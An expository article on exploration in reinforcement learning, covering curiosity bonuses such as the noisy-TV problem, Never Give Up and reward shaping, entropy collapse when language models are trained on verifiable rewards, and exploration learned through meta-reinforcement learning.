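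The problem can also arise without a television. In their tests on Montezuma's Revenge, the random-network team made the game sometimes repeat the agent's last action at random, to stop agents memorising a sequence of moves. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next observation ended up going back and forth between two rooms, because it could not predict whether one more step would take it through the doorway. It averaged 400 points, compared with 8,152 for the random-network agent, whose prediction target always gives the same output for the same picture. An average human scored 4,753. *BYOL-Explore* (2022) later outperformed both the random-network bonus and the method of Pathak and colleagues on the ten hardest Atari games for exploration.

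Rewarding learning progress deals with the problem more directly, since the television's errors stay at 10, 10 and 10 and so bring no reward. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces this remedy to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1991, which makes it the first one proposed. But learning progress is hard to measure. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues knew of no computationally feasible way to do it, and a year later the random-network team still considered such methods computationally demanding and hard to scale.

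### Detachment, and novelty that renews itself

A curiosity bonus fades in places the agent has already visited, so the agent may stop going back through them to reach the places beyond. Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues called this problem detachment in their 2019 paper on Go-Explore, a method designed to prevent it.

Suppose two long roads lead out of the depot, one east and one west. The robot explores the west road as far as the halfway point, collecting bonuses. A few random turns then take it east, where it explores for a month. By the time the eastern bonuses run out, none are left on the near half of the west road either. Plenty remain further west, but the robot's estimates of future reward don't include them because it has never received them. The month of training in the east may also have erased what it had learned about getting to the halfway point. It goes back to delivering parcels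 by the High Street, with half of the west road unexplored. If that half contains a quicker route, the robot has narrowed.

In principle, planning could solve this. Sun and colleagues value each action by the information it should bring immediately plus the information available from wherever it leads. But the number of cases in the exact calculation multiplies with every step of planning. With four possible actions and four possible observations at each step, looking ten steps ahead means considering about a trillion cases. Go-Explore uses less computation by keeping an archive of states it has reached, returning to one of them without exploring on the way, and then exploring from there.

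Never Give Up, which Adrià Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2020, makes the bonus renewable. Its formula is

$$r_t^{\text{int}} = r_t^{\text{episode}} \times \min\{\max\{\alpha_t,\,1\},\,5\}.$$

The first factor is high when the current observation differs from what the agent has seen earlier in the same episode, meaning one play of the game. The memory of those observations is emptied when a new episode begins, which renews the bonus. The second factor, $\alpha_t$, rescales the random-network error to measure novelty over the whole of training. It cannot drop below 1, so familiarity built up over training never removes the bonus completely.

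A bonus that always comes back could keep distracting the agent from its task, so Never Give Up trains one network to follow a family of policies with different values of $\beta$, including zero. The curious policies keep finding new situations, and the policy with $\beta = 0$ learns from them how to score. Never Give Up averaged 8,400 points on Pitfall!, where the random-network agent had averaged -3. Agent57, from the same group later that year, added a controller that chooses between policies using an upper confidence bound rule that discards old results. It was the first system to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the Atari suite. Those scores are also dated, but the design is still relevant because it keeps curious and efficient policies side by side. It relies on episodes because the agent empties its memory between them, and a delivery robot that works without a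 break has no obvious moment to do that.

### Whether the bonus changes the goal

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out when extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Adding reward to guide learning is called reward shaping. Their condition is that the extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ has the form

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\Phi$, the potential, gives each state a number. If $\Phi$ measures how close the robot is to the clinic, driving towards the clinic earns extra reward and driving away costs some. Added up with discounting over an endless run, the terms cancel in pairs:

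$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0),$$

provided that $\Phi$ is bounded. The result depends only on the starting state, so the extra reward changes every policy's total by the same amount and leaves their ranking as it was. Ng and colleagues also showed that this is the only form that is safe whatever the environment and task.

The usual curiosity bonuses don't meet the condition. Counts, prediction errors and information gain are never negative, so an agent can keep collecting them without a later negative reward to offset them. This is why watching television is the robot's best policy under the combined reward.

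Malomgré and Simoens's method preserves the best policies because it requires $\beta$ to decay to zero. They also cite the 1999 theorem to claim that their bonus preserves these policies because it depends only on the state, but a bonus for standing in front of a television also depends only on the state, and it can change which policy is best. A count bonus that shrinks to zero has a similar effect to decaying $\beta$, because the best policy is then the best one for the task alone.

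Designers therefore often want the bonus to fade, so that the agent goes back to optimizing the task reward alone. Fading doesn't guarantee that the agent will find the best policy, since the bonus may vanish before the agent discovers it. A bonus that met the condition from the start could guide a learner's early attempts, but it would give a perfect planner no additional reason to explore.

### Rewards that learn when to stop

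In 2009, Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto proposed giving a learning agent whichever reward leads it to do best over its whole lifetime by some outside measure. That reward can differ from the outside measure and may include a bonus for exploring. They searched for such rewards exhaustively, which limited them to simple ones, such as a preference for certain objects.

In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to produce the reward instead. In each simulated lifetime, a new agent started with a random policy and learned only from this network's rewards. The researchers then adjusted the network so that future agents would collect more task reward over their lifetimes. The network's memory covered the whole of the current lifetime so far, including earlier episodes.

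In one test, the agent had a lifetime of 200 episodes to find and use an invisible goal, which moved only between lifetimes. The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, and then to stop exploring and keep returning there. Bonuses based on visit counts and the prediction-error bonus of Pathak and colleagues kept encouraging exploration after the goal was found, which interfered with using it.

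The learned reward had shifted from encouraging exploration to encouraging exploitation because every training lifetime had exactly one goal. In a world with a second, better goal, the same reward would probably make the agent stick with the first goal instead of looking for the better one.

A learned reward could also bring exploration back. In another test, two objects swapped their rewards every 250 episodes. A few episodes before a swap, the learned reward turned negative for the object the agent currently favoured, which made the agent's choices more varied and helped it adapt. Zheng and colleagues call these experiments, run in small grid worlds, proofs of concept. Within those limits, the experiments show that a learned reward can make exploration decline and return on a learned timetable.

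### Curiosity in newer agents

Researchers have since tested these bonuses in agents that build a model of their world. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) put agents in a grid with lava, which ended the episode, and slippery ice, which made movement partly random. They compared novelty and information gain with empowerment, which rewards an agent for being in states where its actions have many predictable outcomes.

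A simple agent that kept a table of its experience was tested over 10,000 steps and five runs. It discovered the most when it was rewarded for information gain, but it often slipped into the lava while trying to learn exactly how the ice behaved. An agent rewarded for empowerment alone never left its starting state. Adding the two rewards gave a better ratio of discoveries to deaths.

The results were similar but weaker for Dreamer, an agent that learns its world model from pixels and ran for a million steps. Its version of information gain measured the difference between the predicted next state and the state inferred after observing the outcome. That difference can stay large when the outcome is random, so the measure can reward noise much as prediction error does. Gruaz and colleagues also found in simulations that the best bonus depends on the environment and the goal of exploration.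 Information gain was almost always best for visiting every state and for learning an accurate model, while novelty was best for visiting states evenly. A combination of the two came close to the best result throughout.

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *What You Think Is What You See*, gave a curiosity bonus to a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and produces text. Before each action, the model predicts in words what the next picture will show. A small network called a projector converts an internal representation of that prediction into visual features. The bonus is the distance between these features and those of the actual next picture.

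The bonus soon vanished because the projector found superficial ways to match the pictures, even though the part of the model that processes images still had much to learn. The researchers call this problem "curiosity drain". Whenever the projector's error stopped changing for long enough, they reset the projector with new random weights. This brought the bonus back, and success rates rose after each reset. Without the resets, the agent did well at first but fell behind later in training.

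Tests of the method covered five kinds of task, including box-pushing puzzles, navigation and controlling a robot arm, and used a model with about three billion parameters. With frequent (dense) task rewards, the bonus raised the overall score from 0.81 to 0.86. With sparse rewards, the overall score rose from 0.76 to 0.80, and success on the box-pushing puzzles went from 61% to 74%. (The 0.86 appears as a sparse-reward result in the paper's text but under dense rewards in its table.) Performance was best with $\beta$ between 0.1 and 0.3, but at 0.5 curiosity distracted the agent from its task.

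## How training by reward narrows a language model's choices

Most language models that learn from rewards get no curiosity bonus. They explore because they choose their words partly at random, so one model can answer the same question in several ways. Training on rewards tends to reduce this variety, often within a few hundred steps.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, its policy assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and the program draws one. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, and an automatic checker scores each answer, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

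A widely used algorithm called GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem and compares their rewards. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two answers out of eight are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about -0.6. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in answers with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

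### Policy entropy and the loop that lowers it

Policy entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over actions. In state $s$ it is

$$H(\pi\mid s) = -\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\ln \pi(a\mid s),$$

where $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$. The unit is the nat. A policy that always does the same thing has an entropy of zero, and one that chooses evenly among three actions has an entropy of $\ln 3$, or 1.10. For a language model, researchers usually average the entropy over all the tokens in its answers.

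Suppose a model has three strategies for a type of problem. It uses A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time, and they earn average rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0. A simple training step multiplies each probability by the exponential of its reward:

$$0.5\,e^{1}=1.36,\qquad 0.3\,e^{0.8}=0.67,\qquad 0.2\,e^{0}=0.20.$$

Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1 again and gives 0.61, 0.30 and 0.09. Entropy has fallen from 1.03 to 0.88 nats. Repeating the step gives these values:

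| Steps | A | B | C | Entropy (nats) | Chance that B appears in eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 | 94% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.88 | 94% |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.08 | under 0.0001 | 0.27 | 46% |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.01 | under 0.0001 | 0.06 | 8% |

B has almost disappeared even though it earns 80% as much as A. The average reward has risen from 0.74 to more than 0.99, so the training has worked as measured by reward.

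The calculation updates every strategy at every step, as if the model kept trying all of them, but real training can reward only the answers the model gives. By step 20, B appears in about one group of answers in 12, and C has effectively disappeared. Even if the model could have become better at B than at A with practice, it now gets very little practice at B. As entropy falls, the model samples fewer alternatives, so training has fewer to reward, and entropy falls further.

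### Reward bought with entropy

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tracked entropy in 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, using none of the standard methods for keeping entropy high. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the improvement in test scores came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. By step 800 the figures were 94% and 93%, so both changed little in the last two thirds of training.

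They found that a simple curve fitted the relation between entropy $H$ and test accuracy $R$:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b.$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data. With $a=0.1$ and $b=0.6$, for example, accuracy would be 33% at an entropy of 1 nat and would reach its ceiling of 50% at zero, the lowest possible entropy. For one family of models, Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 steps and predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. The curve stayed the same when they changed the training algorithm.

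The curve describes what happens when nobody intervenes. It does not prove that losing entropy causes the improvement, because both happen together during training. It also cannot guide intervention, since taken literally it implies that raising a model's entropy would always make it less accurate. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the relation may not be universal, and that experiments with other models, or with answers taken from another source, have found different patterns.

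Their account of why entropy falls rests on firmer ground. For the kind of update in the three-strategy example, they give the change in entropy from one small step as

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ln \pi(a\mid s),\,A(s,a)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $A(s,a)$ is the action's advantage and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when likelier actions tend to have higher advantages. With the original three strategies and a step of 0.1, the formula predicts that entropy will fall by 0.0126 nats. The exact fall is 0.0131.

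Whether entropy rises or falls depends on which action earns the most reward. If the rewards for A and C are swapped, so that the rarest strategy earns the most, one full step raises entropy from 1.03 to 1.09. Entropy will fall later, once C has become the most likely choice. Language models rarely start in this position, because they have already learned much from text and their most likely answers tend to be right. When Cui and colleagues measured the covariance during training, it stayed positive and was higher on easy problems than on hard ones.

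The formula treats each action's score as a number that training can adjust independently, but in a neural network, changing one score changes others as well. Even so, the measured covariance and fall in entropy followed very similar curves.

### What makes entropy fall faster

Later studies have traced part of the fall to details of the training procedure, including a safety limit called clipping. To save time, GRPO often makes several updates from the same batch of answers, so the later updates use answers from a slightly older policy. The algorithm divides each token's new probability by its old one, and stops pushing the probability further once the ratio leaves a permitted range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. In practice the upper limit mostly holds back rare tokens. A token with a probability of 1% can rise to only 1.2% before the next batch, while a token at 90% can't reach its upper limit,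 which would be 108%.

The experimental results agree on the direction of this effect. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that removing only the upper limit raised entropy, while removing only the lower one reduced it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, found that the updates blocked by the upper limit would mostly have raised entropy, and those blocked by the lower limit would mostly have lowered it. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, give the general rule that rewarding a likely token or penalising an unlikely one lowers entropy, while rewarding an unlikely token or penalising a likely one raises it.

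Researchers disagree about how much harm reusing a batch does. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) found that GRPO lost nearly 90% of its entropy over training, while RLOO, a similar algorithm that uses each batch once, lost considerably less. Xu and colleagues compared eight updates per batch with one and saw almost no difference. In both versions, entropy started at about 0.25 nats, dropped sharply within 50 steps and soon came close to zero. The two groups used different models, and Xu and colleagues' main experiments gave the single-update version a learning rate nearly three times as high, which may have cancelled its advantage. Petrenko and colleagues also expect single-update training to lose entropy when the model's most likely answers are already good, which may have been true of the specialised mathematics model that Xu and colleagues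 used.

Rounding can also lower entropy, because many training systems store numbers in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Petrenko and colleagues proved that rounding the logarithms of the old and new probabilities makes their ratio too high on average. For example, if the rounding error in the logarithm is equally likely to be +0.1 or -0.1, the ratio is multiplied by either 1.105 or 0.905, which average 1.005. Rewarded tokens then reach the upper limit too early and penalised tokens reach the lower limit too late, and both errors lower entropy. In one setting, fixing the rounding and switching to a more precise 16-bit format made entropy rise rapidly instead of collapsing. Petrenko and colleagues suggest that some collapses in earlier papers may have been artefacts of rounding.

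Entropy can fall even when the rewards favour no answer over another. In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) analysed a model that trains repeatedly on its own answers and gets the same reward for every one. Its average update is zero, but each update depends on which answers it draws. Suppose it chooses evenly between two options, and chance shifts the split to either 60–40 or 40–60. The average split is still even, but in both cases entropy has dropped from 0.693 to 0.673 nats. The next step starts from the uneven split, so the drops build up. The proof requires a condition on the shape of the entropy function along each update, and it applies only to the average over many runs, so entropy may still rise on any single step. Huang and colleagues found that the argument also holds when every answer gets a penalty of 1 instead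 of a reward.

Verma's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes a four-billion-parameter model, trained on modest hardware, that learned to answer questions by searching a collection of documents. The model's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 nats over 250 steps. As it fell, the answers in each group and their rewards became more alike, and most of the advantages that drive learning disappeared. The failure was easy to miss because nothing crashed and the reward could still look acceptable. This was a single run, and the book interpolates the curve between the logged start and end points.

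### When the fall is premature

A model that has found the best way to solve its problems should become more predictable. Low entropy can therefore be a sign of either useful convergence or a collapse before the model tried better alternatives. Similarly, the robot that had finished exploring and the one that stopped too soon both took the High Street every day.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several training methods and found that how much entropy they preserved did not predict their accuracy. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, but the larger model trained with it still solved 71% of a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 77% for the best method on that test. The accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov, a method meant to protect entropy, fell from 61% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000, even though its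 entropy had stayed up. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and it had almost stopped giving a final answer in the required form.

Entropy throughout training appears to matter more than its final value. Petrenko and colleagues found that runs with higher entropy throughout training ended with higher accuracy, while runs that differed only in the last few steps did about equally well. This fits the horizon argument, since a discovery near the end of training leaves little time to build on it. The link between entropy and accuracy was stronger on AppWorld, where a model completes tasks by operating simulated apps, than on competition mathematics. Petrenko and colleagues suspect that their starting models had already trained heavily on such mathematics.

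Training a model on a second task is a more direct test. Petrenko and colleagues trained models on either mathematics or AppWorld, then continued training them on the other. Across three runs of each kind, models first trained with GRPO did poorly at the second task, and models that had kept their entropy did better. The GRPO models had narrowed, because they had lost exploration that would still have helped them. Low entropy may partly explain the result by slowing learning. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that, without entropy control, the size of the update signal cannot exceed twice the entropy. The limit is 0.5 at an entropy of 0.25 nats and 0.02 at 0.01 nats.

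Average token entropy can also fail to show whether a model is considering different methods. A model could score high by phrasing one method in a hundred ways, or score low while choosing between two quite different methods at a single token. Engineers who watch only the average may respond to a change in wording and overlook a change in method.

### Whether training adds abilities or only sharpens them

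If training can reward only the answers a model already gives, it might never teach the model anything new. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. Suppose a base model, one not yet trained on rewards, solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. After training, it always solves seven of the problems and never solves the other three. Its pass@1 rises from 5% to 70%, while its pass@128 falls from 99.9% to 70%.

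Yang Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in real models in 2025. Models trained on verifiable rewards did better than their base models with a few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them with many. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made solutions the base models could already produce more likely without adding new ones, an effect often called sharpening.

Petrenko and colleagues list studies that improved a model's accuracy with hardly any information about which answers were right. Some rewarded the model for giving its own most common answer, one used a single problem with a known answer, and another used random rewards. Those rewards could teach the model little or nothing about new methods, so the improvement probably came from making it more likely to use methods it already favoured.

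Training a model on another model's solutions works differently from training by reward. In *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to imitate correct solutions written by a stronger one. Averaged over six mathematics tests, its success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 6.7% to 20.2%, and its success rate over many attempts (128 on five of the tests and 64 on the sixth) rose from 42.4% to 64.0%. When the researchers chose correct solutions to which the small model had assigned low probability, the figures reached 26.2% and 69.0%. The model could evidently learn methods that it had seldom or never produced, but it needed to be shown examples of them.

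The best-known case that training by reward can give a model new abilities is ProRL, which a team at NVIDIA published in 2025. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, logic puzzles and other tasks. They used a penalty to keep the model close to a reference copy of itself, and periodically replaced that copy with the current model. They reported that the trained model solved some problems that the base model could not solve in any number of attempts. On this view, studies that found only sharpening had stopped training too early or used too narrow a range of tasks.

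Another objection is that pass@k counts a right answer even if the reasoning behind it is wrong. Answers in the AIME, a competition often used for these tests, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing uniformly would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Xumeng Wen and colleagues argued in 2025 that the measure therefore overstates base models' ability, and found that trained models kept their lead when the reasoning also had to be correct. On the other side, Fang Wu and colleagues found in *The Invisible Leash*, from the same year, that models trained on rewards, including ProRL's, generally lost more correct answers than they gained when allowed many attempts.

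Some of the disagreement depends on what counts as new. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the whole problem less than once in a quadrillion attempts, so no realistic test would record a success. If training on shorter problems raises its accuracy on each step to 99%, the model will solve the long one about 60% of the time. Training only made it more reliable at steps it could already do, but it can now solve a problem that it could not solve before. Reward can't teach the model a method if it never produces an essential step, because there is nothing for the reward to strengthen.

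Cui and colleagues take a middle position. They think the ceiling is real when entropy runs out, but they attribute it to the loss of entropy rather than to a built-in limit of reinforcement learning. If they are right, preventing that loss should let training improve the model further.

### Methods that keep entropy up

A fixed bonus for entropy, the obvious remedy, never worked for long in Verma's runs, because the pressure towards collapse changes during training and the bonus doesn't. A small bonus failed to stop the collapse, and a large one trained the model to favour randomness, which made its output incoherent.

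DAPO, published by Qiying Yu and colleagues in 2025, changes the clipping instead. It raises the upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower limit at 0.8, a change known as Clip-higher. A rewarded token at 1% can now rise to 1.28% in one batch. Cui and colleagues targeted the covariance directly. Their Clip-Cov method leaves a small random share of the high-covariance tokens out of the update. KL-Cov keeps the tokens with the highest covariance in the update but penalises the policy for large changes to their probabilities.

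verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page in the documentation of an open-source training library, gives the team's results. The scores are percentages, and the averages cover seven mathematics tests.

| Method | 7B model, average | 32B model, average | 32B model, AIME 2024 | 32B model, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 21.8 | 84.2 |
| GRPO with Clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 | 35.6 | 77.2 |
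| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 32.3 | 87.0 |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 36.8 | 84.6 |

The gains are larger for the bigger model and for the harder test, although AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. With clip-higher, the smaller model's average barely changed, and the larger model's MATH-500 score fell by seven points. The printed averages differ by up to 1.3 points from a plain mean of the seven scores, and a plain mean would put Clip-Cov slightly ahead of KL-Cov for the smaller model. The inventors of two of the methods ran these tests themselves, and a Clip-Cov run later failed, which shows that the results depend on the setting.

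Verma tried the same tools on the search model. Clip-higher delayed the collapse long enough that it would have looked like a fix in a shorter test. Adding Clip-Cov kept entropy between about 0.64 and 0.73 throughout the run. That version ranked best in its family, but its early scores came from only about 36 questions per dataset. On 500 questions, its score on one dataset fell from 66.7% to 55.6%.

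Other methods adjust themselves as training proceeds. Petrenko and colleagues' REPO replaces each token's advantage with

$$A_{\text{REPO}} = A - \beta\,\big(\ln\pi - \overline{\ln\pi}\big),$$

where $\overline{\ln\pi}$ is the policy's average log-probability at that point. The term in brackets is negative for unlikely tokens, so they get extra credit when $\beta$ is positive. If entropy falls below its starting value, the program doubles the strength of the correction, and if entropy rises above that value the program halves it and can eventually reverse it. A second method, ADAPO, moves DAPO's upper clipping limit up or down for the same purpose. Both scored higher than the methods they modify. The best AppWorld result in the paper, however, came from plain RLOO with the rounding problem fixed. It completed 79% of the ordinary test tasks and 71% of the harder ones, without any explicit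 control of entropy.

In every batch, Xu and colleagues balance the updates that lower entropy against those that raise it. If the former would take away 3 units and the latter would add 1, their method multiplies them by 0.5 and 1.5 respectively, so that each comes to 1.5. They report that it had the best final performance of the methods they compared, on two models and six tests. *EntroPIC* (2025) similarly uses feedback to adjust the balance between rewarded answers, which tend to lower entropy, and penalised ones, which tend to raise it. Chen and colleagues vary the clipping limits on a schedule, for example to raise entropy in the first half of training and lower it in the second. Before reinforcement learning begins, Mu and colleagues select unlikely but correct solutions, which give the model a higher starting entropy. They report that its entropy stays higher through later training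 on rewards.

None of these methods estimates the value of information. REPO holds entropy near its starting level whether or not the model has anything left to discover, just as a visit-count bonus rewards trying a new street whether or not it could be quicker. The methods can keep entropy from collapsing too early, but they can also delay convergence when it would be useful. A schedule that lets entropy fall late in training at least follows the pattern a rational explorer would.

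### Penalties on length and effort

Engineers also narrow a model's behaviour on purpose, because long answers cost money. The simplest penalty subtracts a charge for each token:

$$r = \text{correct} - \lambda n,$$

where "correct" is 1 or 0, $n$ is the length of the answer in thousands of tokens and $\lambda$ is the price per thousand.

Suppose a model's first approach to a problem takes 1,000 tokens and works 80% of the time. Spending another 1,000 tokens to check the result and try a second approach raises the success rate to 90%. This adds 0.1 to the expected reward but incurs a penalty of $\lambda$, so it is worthwhile only if $\lambda$ is below 0.1. On harder problems, where a second attempt raises the success rate from 20% to 60%, it is worthwhile if $\lambda$ is below 0.4.

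If the penalty for a second attempt is 0.2, a model that can tell easy problems from hard ones should check only the hard ones. Otherwise, it has to follow one rule for both. If nine problems in ten are easy, a second attempt adds only 0.13 to the reward on average, which is less than the penalty. The model therefore does best by never checking, and its success rate on hard problems drops from 60% to 20%. This is a reasonable saving, given what the model can distinguish, if 0.2 reflects the value of the tokens to the user. If the engineers chose 0.2 to make a chart of answer lengths look better, the model has lost worthwhile exploration.

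GRPO can greatly amplify a small length penalty. When every answer in a group is right, their rewards differ only because of length. With a penalty of 0.001 per 1,000 tokens, the rewards for two right answers of 900 and 1,100 tokens differ by only 0.0002. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the shorter answer gets an advantage of +1 and the longer one gets -1. On problems the model always solves, training therefore pushes it towards shorter answers just as strongly with almost any size of penalty, unless the engineers remove the division or apply the penalty in some other way.

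A penalty can also aim at a target instead of the shortest possible answer. Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck's L1 (2025) states a desired length in the prompt and gives the reward

$$r = \text{correct} - \alpha\,|n_{\text{target}} - n|,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The trained model follows the requested length fairly closely, and its accuracy rises as the allowance grows. Aggarwal and Welleck also counted words that indicate different kinds of reasoning. Words associated with checking and self-correction were about twice as frequent in answers of 4,096 tokens as in answers of 512. Most words associated with exploring alternatives became less frequent in the longer answers, although "alternatively" was an exception.

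This is some evidence that a tight budget reduces backtracking, and weaker evidence about whether it makes the model try fewer alternatives. The model's wording is a rough guide to either, since it can write "wait" and carry on as before. The comparison is also between budgets for one trained model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. To do that, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the penalty, then count the approaches each version abandons and the different methods it tries on the same problems.

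Penalties on actions raise the same question. Verma trained a search model with a reward for correct answers and several rewards for good behaviour, including a penalty on excess searches. When Verma removed the behavioural rewards, the model searched far more without giving better answers, so those rewards had prevented at least some useless searching. Verma removed them all together, so the result doesn't show how much the search penalty did alone. Some test questions required combining facts from several documents, and the model began to get a few of these right only when it learned to make about 2.5 searches per question. A penalty that made it stop after one search would have looked efficient on the simpler questions but left it unable to answer these.

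## Exploration as a learned skill, and how a changed environment erodes it

Verma's search model learned to search more without any reward for curiosity, because extra searches led to more right answers. A system with a memory can learn to explore in the same way when it trains on many different tasks. If the tasks change while training continues, it can lose the habit.

### How a policy learns to probe first

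*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) used a recurrent neural network for this kind of training, known as meta-reinforcement learning. The network's memory is a set of internal numbers that it carries from each step to the next. At every step, it receives the current state, its last action, the reward that followed and a signal showing whether an episode has just ended. It works on each task for several episodes in a row and keeps its memory throughout. The program then clears the memory and draws a new task.

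Training adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over the series of episodes, so a poor first episode can be worthwhile if it improves the later ones enough.

In one test, the agent had two attempts to find a target in an unfamiliar maze. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the target and lost 0.04 for every step. In small mazes, its successful routes averaged 52 steps on the first attempt and 39 on the second. The weights did not change between attempts, so the improvement came from the network's memory of the first attempt. Occasionally the agent lost track of the target and searched for it again. These figures come from the best training run, and performance varied greatly between runs.

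*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, says the goal of maximising reward over several episodes implicitly requires exploration. *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says that if training reaches its optimum, the network mimics the Bayes-optimal policy. It would then explore as much as an agent that calculated the value of information exactly, but its exploration would be a learned habit.

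Training by reward does not always teach a network to explore as well as it can. With five slot machines and ten rounds, Duan and colleagues' network scored 6.7 on average, compared with 6.6 for an approximation of the Gittins index. With 50 machines and 500 rounds, it scored 438.9, compared with 463.7 for the approximation. The researchers then trained the same kind of network to copy the Gittins choices, and it matched their score, so the network could evidently carry out the better strategy but had not learned it from reward.

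In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) designed a bandit problem that tests whether an agent will give up immediate reward for information. The agent makes five choices among eleven options. One of the first ten options gives a reward of 5, and the other nine give 1. The eleventh gives between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identifies the best option, so a reward of 0.2 means that option 2 gives 5. On the first choice, the eleventh option gives 0.55 on average and each of the others gives 1.4, so an agent that maximised its next reward would avoid the eleventh. But choosing it once and then the best option four times earns 20.55 on average, while trying the other options one by one until the best one turns up earns only 11. The trained agent chose the eleventh option first and the best option from then on.

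Random variation still helped the network learn. Wang and colleagues gave it a bonus for entropy while training it on the bandit problems, and reduced that bonus to zero by the end of training. The trained policy then explored without the bonus.

Learned exploration fits the tasks that produced it. Wang and colleagues trained some agents on pairs of options whose chances of giving a reward always added up to 1, so trying either option gave information about both. This training hurt the agents' performance when they were tested on options whose chances were unrelated. Another agent trained on options whose chances changed during an episode, slowly in some episodes and quickly in others. It gave more weight to recent results when changes were fast, although it could infer the speed of change only from its own rewards.

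### What has to be in place

Gwern's essay *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* lists conditions for curiosity to emerge from training on reward. The environment must contain novelty the agent could not have learned in advance, but not so much that new knowledge is useless. The agent must be able to turn what it learns into reward, live long enough to regain what it gave up to learn it, and be able to remember it. "Remove any of those and curiosity is no longer useful", Gwern writes, and it stops emerging.

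A delivery robot that trains in only one unchanging town does not meet the novelty condition. Training can store the best route in its weights, so the robot doesn't need to learn to look for one. If the streets were rearranged after every trip, looking would also be useless, because what the robot found on one trip would not help it on the next.

Duan and colleagues' results support the condition about lifespan. On randomly generated tasks with many possible states, their network beat every standard method when it had ten episodes per task, but several methods did better than it with 100. The researchers think it did well with ten episodes because it had learned to start exploiting sooner, since there was too little time to learn the whole task.

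In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Micah Rentschler and Jesse Roberts tested three conditions: tasks that repeat, memory, and training that credits an action with rewards in later episodes. They adapted a language model with three billion parameters to estimate the value of each action from a record of recent actions, observations and rewards, and gave it no exploration bonus. The tasks were a bandit with three options and a small grid with holes to avoid and a goal to find, where faster routes earned more.

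After each episode, the program had a $1/n$ chance of switching to a new task, so a task lasted $n$ episodes on average. A score of 0 means the agent did no better than random play, and 1 means it did as well as an agent that already knew the task.

| Average episodes per task | Memory (tokens) | Bandit score | Grid score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,024 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
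| 3 | 1,024 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 1,024 | 0.043 | -0.050 |
| 30 | 256 | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| 30 | 128 | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| 30 | 64 | 0.547 | -0.001 |
| 30 | 32 | -0.052 | not reported |

With long-lasting tasks and the largest memory, the bandit agent beat Thompson sampling (0.614) and ε-greedy (0.499). Its score fell to about the level of random play either when tasks stopped repeating or when its memory shrank to 32 tokens. The grid agent needed more memory because its episodes were longer.

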